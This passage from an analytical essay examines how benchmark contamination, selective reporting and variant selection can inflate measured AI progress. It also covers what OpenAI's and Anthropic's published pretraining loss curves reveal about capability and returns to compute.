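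Inflation is likely to grow because larger training datasets have more room for copies and near-copies of test questions, and because those questions spread across the internet as the benchmark ages. Larger models may also memorize more. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to about 10 copies hardly changed accuracy, but around 100 copies raised it close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to the level of uncontaminated models.

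Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training data. If all the models in a family train on the same leaked questions and the larger ones memorize more of them, the within-family slope will be too steep.

But adding fresh text weakened the effect in these experiments. Training on more new data improved the test predictions of uncontaminated models and worsened those of heavily contaminated ones. A developer with more compute usually increases both model size and data, which change the effect in opposite directions. Schaeffer and colleagues worked with models far smaller than any at the frontier, so their results don't show which change matters more there.

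Contamination can also flatten a curve when the test is easy. A model that would score 95 percent without contamination can gain at most 5 points from copied answers, while one that would score 60 percent can gain up to 40. The GSM1k results fit this pattern, with clear gaps in some weaker models and almost none in the strongest. Inflation that grows with compute is more plausible on moderately difficult public tests, where strong models can still gain many points.

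### Choosing which scores to publish

Selection can inflate a score even if the training data are perfectly clean. In the simplest case, a developer runs a model on many benchmarks and publishes only the flattering results. Suppose the developer runs eight benchmarks, and the scores vary independently around the values the model's capability predicts. If the developer publishes the best four, their average will be about 0.73 standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about the typical error in the ECI's original fit, the published average is about 7 points too high.

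Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 and later, nine on which a major developer had reported a score and ten on which none had. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about 3 ECI points, which is a fifth of a year's progress.

Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large or larger, so the result was not statistically significant (average p-value 0.22). It is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias. A real gap could come from selective reporting, training aimed at the reported tests, or both. The current ECI uses developers' own reports mostly for older benchmarks, which limits the effect of selective reporting on the newest part of the curve.

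### The best of ten variants

Near the end of development, a company may have many versions of a model with slightly different training. Suppose ten versions are equally capable, and each takes a test once. Their scores will still differ because of luck. The probability that a particular version scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above its true level is 6.7 percent. The probability that at least one of the ten does so is:

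$$1 - 0.933^{10} \approx 0.50$$

On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above that version's true level. For a test with 200 questions and a true success rate of 50 percent, one standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 55 percent. If someone retests the winning version on fresh questions, the expected score is 50 percent.

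| Equally capable variants | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants. A developer that goes from 10 variants to 100 adds only about one standard deviation to its best score. This kind of selection would steepen a long curve substantially only if the number of variants grew enormously or the scores were very noisy.

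Real variants also differ in ability, and finding a better one is a legitimate reason to test them. If the true differences between variants are as large as the random errors, half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real and half is luck. An outsider who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of it to discount.

Related models also tend to get the same questions right or wrong. If their random errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, because luck that all the variants share doesn't affect which one scores highest. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of small Qwen models. For the average score on two benchmarks, it was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated whole MMLU subjects as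 the sample. The best of ten variants would then score about 1.1 or 0.4 standard deviations too high, instead of 1.5.

Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard is better than the model ranked just below it. For 391 of the claims, the gap in scores was too small to support them, even before allowing for hidden variants. A trend over several years can still be visible despite errors of that size, because the scores of the earliest and latest models are much further apart.

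### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of testing many variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula converts the votes into ratings, much as in chess. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. The developers could choose not to publish the ratings of variants they rejected.

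The lead authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they tested the effect with Cohere's models. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but gave inconsistent figures of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the size of this gain depended entirely on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Arena also said that the gain would fade as new users voted, that the identical models' ratings had overlapping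 margins of error, and that any developer could test private variants if there was capacity.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that the researchers' simulation did not separate finding a variant that really is better, which a benchmark is supposed to do, from picking one that got lucky. This is a fair criticism of the large simulated gains, but it doesn't remove the problem of luck. The margins of error on the two identical models were about 21 points each way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so a 17-point difference between them is unremarkable. But with that much error, the best of 27 equally capable and independent variants would score about 22 points too high. Arena's lower estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which would require roughly five times as many votes.

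New votes can correct the winner's rating, but they don't show how the rejected variants did. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response didn't address this point, and that the policy encouraged companies to game the system. Arena has since promised that if a developer tests more than 10 variants at once, it will label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model has collected another 2,000 votes.

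Private testing also gives developers more of the users' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI received 20.4 percent. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

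Ho and colleagues did not use Arena ratings, so private testing on Arena did not inflate their index directly. The same selection can happen on any benchmark that a developer runs before release, and outsiders know even less about how often this happens.

### Scores from different set-ups

A score also depends on the prompt, the tools available to the model and the program that marks the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a widely used testing program that marked only about 70 percent of a mathematics benchmark's reference solutions as correct. If that error rate had applied to models' answers, a model that solved 60 percent of the problems would have scored 42 percent. An analyst who compared that score with a newer model's score from the corrected program would have overstated progress by 18 points.

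Some developers also build elaborate software around a model to maximize its score on one benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out such systems, including many built for SWE-bench Verified, because their scores would not represent the model's general ability.

The ECI takes each model's highest score across settings, which adds some selection bias of its own. If a newer model has five settings for thinking time and an older one has only one, the newer model gets five chances at a lucky score. Most of the gain from longer thinking is probably real, so counting all of it as luck would overcorrect. Comparing models at one setting chosen in advance would remove the extra chances but also hide some models' best performance.

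### How the choice of benchmarks affects the slope

An index's builders decide which skills it covers. Epoch AI, whose collection supplied the benchmarks for Ho and colleagues, prioritises tests that measure economically valuable tasks, are not yet saturated and are widely used by AI researchers. These criteria are sensible, but researchers are more likely to keep using a test on which new models make visible progress. Tests on which scores stay near zero for years get less attention and fewer results, so they influence the curve less. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably favours areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

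Another bias can arise when a new benchmark includes only questions that current models fail. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 questions. Today's best model can't solve 500 of them, and it solves each of the other 500 half the time. The developer runs the model once and keeps the questions it got wrong, about 750 of them. The model's score on this set is zero by construction. A second model with exactly the same ability should solve about 125 of the 750, or 17 percent. A chart with both scores would show a clear improvement even though the models are equally able.

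Running the first model again would fix this error, because it would also solve about 17 percent the second time. But a rerun can't fix selection for one model's lasting weaknesses. If the author kept only the problems that model was bad at, other models of equal ability would still have an advantage.

Choosing questions that existing models fail makes those models look too weak compared with later ones in a stitched index. If authors build each new generation of tests in the same way, the bias repeats at each link, so the curve is too steep but can remain straight. The curve could bend when authors change their method, for instance by switching to tasks copied from people's work.

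### Plots that keep only the record-setters

Many charts of AI progress show only the models that had the highest score when they came out. This avoids clutter from small and cheap models, but it selects models by score, the quantity on the vertical axis. Suppose ten companies start at the same score and each use ten times more compute for their next model. Five gain 10 index points and five gain 2, so the average gain is 6 points. The record rises by 10 points, however, and the chart leaves out the five models that gained only 2.

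A chart that shows only record-setting models would leave out large models with unimpressive scores, such as Llama 4 Behemoth. These are some of the most important data points for judging whether larger training runs still improve performance, because diminishing returns would produce such models.

A chart that plots only record scores also can't show a decline. If the best score stays at 150 for a year, the chart gains no new points, and a line fitted to the earlier records stays the same. Readers can see the gap if the horizontal axis shows dates, but they may see no sign of it if the axis shows compute.

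Luck also inflates records. Suppose ten leading models have equal true capability, and the errors in their index scores are independent with a standard deviation of 2 ECI points. The record will be about 3 points too high. Early in the series, with only two such models, it would have been about 1 point too high. This adds about 2 points to the rise over the whole period, which is small compared with the recent pace of 14 points a year. Leaving out disappointing models could therefore distort the estimated return on compute much more than lucky scores do.

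The estimated trend also depends on the starting date. When Ho and colleagues added the sparser data from before 2023, their estimate of the yearly rise among record-setting models fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units.

### What remedies exist, and what they leave of the trend

Keeping a test private is the most direct protection against its questions ending up in training data. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k unpublished, but to test commercial models they had to send the problems to the companies that run them, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. OpenAI recommends paying experts to write private tasks, as in its own benchmark GDPval, but admits that this is expensive. Keeping a test private also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions.

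Replacing a contaminated benchmark can introduce other faults. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete bug fix. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken.

Fresh questions help with both contamination and selection, because a model can't have memorized them and a variant chosen for a lucky score is tested again. Rerunning all the models with one set-up, as Epoch AI does for the benchmarks it runs itself, removes differences in prompts and marking. *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2025) argues that developers should publish how much their training data overlap with public tests, or release the data. Giving every model the same practice before a test works well for open models,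 but it takes extra compute and suitable practice material, and outsiders can't freely retrain most frontier models.

The remaining check is to refit the index with some benchmarks left out. When Ho and colleagues left out benchmarks at random, the median yearly rise barely changed (0.54 units instead of 0.55), so the trend does not depend on any small group of benchmarks. But this check would not detect a bias that affects most benchmarks.

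The comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks is more informative about bias, because developers had less reason to train for the unreported ones or select favourable scores on them. The gap between the two groups was 0.12 units, while the within-family slope was 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute. Even if the whole gap had appeared during a single tenfold increase, it could have hidden a fall in returns of about 30 percent, but not a halving. That limit is provisional, because the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and the true gap could be more than twice as large. The comparison would also miss any bias from near-copies that inflated scores on both groups.

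## Does pretraining loss tell the same story?

The checks so far all use benchmark scores, which can saturate, be inflated by test questions in the training data, or be biased in favor of the developer that publishes them. Pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting the next token, avoids most of these problems. Outsiders could rarely use it to judge frontier models because developers kept the figures secret. OpenAI published its loss figures on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4.

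### What the number means

To measure loss, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and looks up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. In Raschka's example, the model reads "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate". If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50 percent, the loss on that token is 0.69. If it gave 5 percent, the loss is 3.0. The published figure is the average over all $n$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct token $i$:

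$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

This average is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is $e^L$.

Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same task, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Dividing the loss by 0.69 gives bits per token. At a loss of 0.99, a million tokens compress to about 179 kilobytes, and at 0.76 they compress to about 137 kilobytes. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, the team behind GPT-4.5 saw pretraining as compression and preferred loss to task benchmarks for this reason.

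Benchmark scores cannot rise above 100 percent. Loss has a floor, but the newest models are still improving, so they have not reached it. The same text works for GPT-3.5 and for a model from late 2026, so nobody has to estimate how hard the test is or link old tests to new ones. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not lower its perplexity (the exponential of loss), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

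Measuring loss still requires someone to choose the text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test called Paloma that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, instead of assuming that results on one kind carry over to the others.

### OpenAI's 13 base models

Pachocki's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later OpenAI models have gone below 0.8. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37 percent, compared with 40 percent at 0.91 and 47 percent at 0.76.

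Loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, released between them, had a lower loss of about 0.876. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 only roughly matched GPT-4.5, and the large improvement came after that. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

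In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. A drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one.

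The factor of seven is imprecise. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the range at four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The second line covers only about nine months, so a few models determine its slope.

The comparison depends heavily on which models are included. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876, and OpenAI had a model at about 0.76 by November 2026. Between those two models, loss fell by an average of at least 0.066 a year, about three times the earlier rate instead of seven. The fall in 2026 looks steeper on the full chart because OpenAI had gone back to base models with higher loss after GPT-4.5. Both calculations show loss falling faster than before, but the sevenfold figure partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to release in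 2025.

### Delayed gains arriving together

The simplest explanation for the bend in METR's plot is that OpenAI had two years of improvements waiting. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend. gw also considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years.

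On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then used computing capacity it had previously been unable to use. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up further, especially if the runs overlapped. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

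A backlog can create a sharp bend even if research never speeds up. If better methods would lower the loss by 0.05 every year, but a company has to keep using its old base model for two years, its published loss stays flat and then drops by 0.10 with the next model. The same arithmetic roughly fits OpenAI's figures, since a steady fall of 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 would have reached 0.76 by November 2026.

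This explanation fits the timing well, and it makes the bend a poor basis for a forecast. A company can release a backlog only once, so loss would not keep falling at 0.156 a year unless something else sustained that rate. The figures also can't rule out a real acceleration in research, because a burst of new ideas in early 2026 would produce a similar curve.

### Could the bend come from the measurement?

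Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that the set of held-out code is small.

A small sample would be a weak explanation on its own for the drop from 0.91 to below 0.8. Suppose the set had 100,000 tokens, and the difference between two models' losses varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical error in the average difference would be 0.5/√100,000, or about 0.0016. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real error could be several times larger, but still far smaller than the drop. Differences of a few thousandths between models could easily be noise.

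The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could matter more. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens. Each token then covers more text, and a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of 0.91/0.95, or 0.958. GPT-4o's reported 0.904 would then be a real improvement of nearly 6 percent. Such an error would make the early part of the curve too flat and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It would not explain the later drop unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

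A change in training data is harder to dismiss. A developer that trains on more code, or on code more like its own codebase, will lower the model's loss on that codebase without improving the model equally elsewhere. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that may still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, some of the bend would be specific to code. A second loss curve, measured on ordinary prose, would help separate that effect from general improvement.

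### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check, because the company measured different models on different text. Its curve runs from Claude 1 to the most capable system it uses internally. After Anthropic published, METR added a comparison to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

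Two separate measurements agree, which makes an error unique to OpenAI's data less likely. Anthropic's milder bend also fits the backlog explanation, since a company that had kept improving its base models would have had less to catch up on.

The heights of the two curves can't be compared, as Kaplan notes, because each company tests on its own code and in its own units. Code full of repeated boilerplate is easier to predict than compact code, so the same model might have a loss of 0.6 on the first and 0.9 on the second. A company with a lower loss may therefore have more predictable code, not a better model. Different tokenizers also affect the loss, as the example above shows. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the tokenizer effect, but the companies would still be testing on different text.

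oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports that only the slopes of the curves can be compared. Even slopes need some care. On very predictable code there is little loss left to remove, so the same improvement in a model produces a smaller yearly fall. The safest comparison is of when each curve bends and by what proportion. Developers could compare levels too if they agreed on one text, kept it out of everyone's training data and reported loss per character.

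### Same loss, very different scores

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki is mainly about what loss leaves out. He set OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers for seven models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
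| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while loss fell only 0.002. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The three Claude models gained 10 points at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

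A clear gain in capability with almost no change in loss appears on both indices, so Anthropic's private benchmarks are not responsible for the pattern. On the public index, Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, and their 90 percent intervals do not overlap.

Kaplan concludes that pretraining loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound, because reinforcement learning can add a great deal to what a good base model can do. Faisal points out that a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

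The same table also contains some evidence for loss as a measure. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair to compare because both were released without the kind of reasoning training used for o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. It also came out nine months later and probably had better post-training, so loss may not explain the whole difference. The comparison with o3 shows only that loss is a bad way to rank models with very different post-training, not that better pretraining has stopped helping.

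Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a legal or voluntary limit, because developers could change the measured loss by altering how they arrange training or format the test, and could shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. A research team that measures its own models for its own use has little reason to manipulate the loss.

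### Why the indices have no matching bend

METR finds no break in either the ECI or its own MCI around February 2026, although it would expect base-model loss to reflect at least some aspects of intelligence. The lack of a break is puzzling if loss and the index are two measures of the same thing. If capability depended smoothly on loss alone, a sudden sevenfold change in the slope of loss would cause a sevenfold change in the slope of the index, whatever units the index used.

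Since the index also depends on post-training, we can write it as a sum:

$$C = g(L) + R$$

Here $g(L)$ is the contribution of pretraining, which grows as the loss $L$ falls, and $R$ is everything else, including reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year, 1 from better pretraining and 13 from $R$. If loss then falls seven times faster, pretraining contributes about 7 points a year. The total can stay at 14 only if $R$'s contribution falls from 13 to 7 at the same time.

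The coincidence is more striking because a small fall in loss seems to raise the index a lot. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ by 0.028 in loss and 10 points on the AECI. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 56 index points a year, four times the recent pace of the ECI record. One pair of models is weak evidence for this rate, but even a quarter of it would equal the whole yearly gain.

METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on December 5, 2026. According to Techkoll, models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Getting better at this can raise benchmark results even when loss barely changes. The balance between low loss and effective token use has varied across OpenAI's models over time, and both the ECI and the researchers' own MCI let models use output tokens flexibly.

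OpenAI's history fits this idea. From GPT-4o to o3, the models became much better at using long reasoning while the loss stayed flat. In 2026, the base models improved quickly, and if the benefit from extra output tokens grew more slowly then, the index could have stayed on a straight line through both periods. METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a research note that has had less review than its full reports.

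Some support comes from *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), which collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. Loss would then mostly measure what a model can work out without written reasoning, while the index measures what it can do with as much writing as it needs. If METR's hypothesis is right, OpenAI's 2026 models should show clearly faster progress on tests without written reasoning, even though they do not on the index.

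The indices and OpenAI's loss figures also cover different companies. The record ECI score belongs to whichever developer is ahead, and in late 2026 that was often Anthropic, whose loss curve has a weaker bend. A fair comparison would use only OpenAI's models on both charts. This difference in coverage has mattered before. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the 2024 speed-up in the ECI record came from OpenAI's models alone. It happened while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat.

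### How closely does loss predict benchmark scores?

Important changes in a model can have little effect on its loss, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with whether a solution is correct. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model must get 10 particular ones right. Raising its probability of getting each of those right from 50 to 95 percent lowers the average loss by only 0.006, but if the 10 are independent, the chance of a correct solution rises from 0.1 to 60 percent. A model could lower its average loss by the same amount by getting slightly better at predicting brackets and variable names in the other 990 tokens, and solve no more problems.

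Multiple-choice accuracy can also differ between models with the same loss. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones too. Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 30 percent. The first gives 40 percent to one wrong option and chooses it. The second spreads the remaining 70 percent evenly over three wrong options, about 23 percent each, and chooses correctly. Their loss on the question is identical, but only the second model scores a point. Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but not if larger models systematically become more confident in particular wrong answers.

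In practice, loss is easier to predict than benchmark scores. Patel (2026), who works on forecasting language model performance, writes that loss scales predictably with compute and extrapolates very well, but is only weakly tied to the capabilities developers care about. Two models with nearly identical loss can behave very differently on a particular task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raised a similar objection to OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki linked a loss of 0.76 to new mathematics after the results were known, but others can check his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70.

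Pretraining loss is much more closely connected to broad performance trends than to performance on single tasks. A composite index averages over many tasks, so the peculiarities of one test matter less. Earlier research by Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only after loss falls below a certain level, which suggests that low enough loss is necessary for them even if it isn't sufficient.

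The best estimate of what pretraining loss misses in such an index comes from open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure on the same text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with the same base perplexity, the ECI rises 52 percent as fast as the record for open-weight models as a whole, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If that record rose by 10 points a year, about 5 of those points would come without any improvement in loss.

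Ivanov got similar results for loss on code, web text and miscellaneous pretraining data. This eases the worry that loss on code measures a narrow skill, at least for open models. OpenAI's curve could still reflect an improvement specific to its code data. Ivanov also warns that the estimate of 52 percent for post-training's share may not transfer to closed frontier models, whose developers may use reinforcement learning differently. OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 suggest a much larger share, since the index rose a lot while the loss barely changed.

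### Loss by date, not by compute

Both companies published loss by date, although the original scaling laws relate loss to compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. When loss is plotted by date, a fall may come from a larger training run, a better method or better data, just as a rise in the index may. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but this is too imprecise to place them on a plot of loss against compute.

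GPT-4.5 comes closest to a test of returns to scale, because OpenAI was aiming for roughly ten times more compute than GPT-4. Under the 2020 scaling law, a tenfold increase lowers loss by about 11 percent, which would take GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to 0.81. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4.5 is 0.876, a fall of less than 4 percent.

This return may be less disappointing than it looks, because the 2020 law was fitted to web text and had no floor. If the loss on OpenAI's code had a floor of 0.6, only the remaining 0.31 of GPT-4's loss could fall. Lowering that part by 11 percent gives 0.276, and adding back the floor gives the reported 0.876. I chose 0.6 to make the numbers match, so this is no evidence that the floor exists, but it does show that GPT-4.5's result is compatible with the usual scaling law. A smaller increase in compute than OpenAI intended, or the change of tokenizer, could also explain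 the gap.

The same uncertainty makes it impossible to work out how much compute the fall in 2026 would have required. Without a floor, going from 0.91 to 0.76 at the 2020 exponent takes about 37 times as much compute with an unchanged method, so a bigger training run could account for most of the fall. With a floor of 0.6, it takes more than 500,000 times as much, which no developer could have supplied, so nearly all of the improvement would have to come from better methods or data. The loss curve bends downwards in both cases, so the bend can't show how much of the fall came from extra compute.

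## If no bend is visible, do returns to scale continue?

The published loss figures are organized by date, so the last step of the argument depends on the capability chart. If many increases in compute have produced no bend in that chart, the next tenfold increase should add about as much as the previous one.

### The case for yes

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed one power law across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Ho and colleagues found a nearly straight line on their index across models from many developers. No accepted theory predicts where either relationship ends. As a rough rule, if the end could come anywhere, a trend that has lasted for $n$ orders of magnitude has an $n/(n+1)$ chance of lasting one more, or 89 percent after eight. The rule assumes that no special change, such as a shortage of data or money, is about to occur.

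Predictions of a plateau have also done badly so far. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. That same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "there is no wall". The best model on the ECI at the time, o1-mini, scores 136.6 in data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026, by which time the record was 174. Ho and colleagues found that even a straight line drawn through the record-setting models in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Raschka, among others, still defends Altman's view.

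But Sutskever was talking about pretraining, and the index rose largely for other reasons. Every model that set a record after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, roughly as Sutskever had described. gw attributes that flat stretch to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining. If so, it isn't evidence of poor returns. Capability has not plateaued since 2024, but there is little direct evidence from this period about what extra training compute achieves when the method stays the same.

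### What each further gain costs

Even a perfectly straight line on this chart describes diminishing returns in the everyday sense. If capability follows $C = k \ln F + b$, with $F$ for training compute, the gain from one more operation is:

$$\frac{dC}{dF} = \frac{k}{F}$$

The gain per operation is inversely proportional to the compute already in use. At the within-family slope of 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 ECI points. At the chip price assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, which is $126 million more than a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or $14 million per point. The next nine points, at 10²⁷ FLOP, cost $140 million each, and the nine after that cost $1.4 billion each. The claim that returns to scale will continue means that $k$ will stay constant, and the cost per point rises this way even if it does.

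In 2025, Toby Ord, who also questioned the shape of OpenAI's loss curve, described a "scaling paradox": AI has improved very quickly, yet the scaling laws that inspired the investment show extremely poor returns, with a millionfold increase in compute needed to halve the loss. These laws are regular enough to predict how much the next increase in compute will lower the loss, but that doesn't show the improvement is worth the money.

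The usual reply is that value may grow faster than the index. DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who describes progress on the ECI as "a straight line (at best)" because an exponential curve fits the data worse. But equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of task length, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in task length measured in hours.

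Task length still grows more slowly than compute. Combining Ho and colleagues' conversion from index to time horizon $H$ with their slope for compute gives:

$$H \propto F^{\,3.69k} = F^{\,0.62}$$

Ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 4.2 times as long, and doubling the time horizon takes about three times as much compute. For value to rise as fast as cost, a task ten times as long would have to be worth about 41 times as much.

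That is possible for some work. A model that can finish a whole project saves people from dividing it into pieces and checking each one. Revenue growth gives the reply some support. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year.

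Revenue also depends on better methods, wider adoption and prices, so it can't measure $k$. It also doesn't account for the cost of running the models, and Ord has argued that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. But a company whose revenue grows faster than its compute bill can afford to keep paying more for each index point for some time, even if $k$ never improves.

### How a fall in returns can hide

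The yearly rise of the index has two parts. If compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and better methods add $\Delta b$, then:

$$\text{yearly rise} = k \ln g + \Delta b$$

A chart of progress over time shows only the total. The first row of the table below uses the within-family slope, the frontier trend of 0.55 units a year, and an assumed 4.5-fold annual growth in compute. The other rows change some of these numbers.

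| Scenario | $k$ | Yearly compute growth | Rise from compute | Rise from methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.168 | 4.5× | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Returns halve, methods improve faster | 0.084 | 4.5× | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Returns halve, compute grows faster | 0.084 | 20× | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Returns hold, compute growth slows | 0.168 | 1.5× | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

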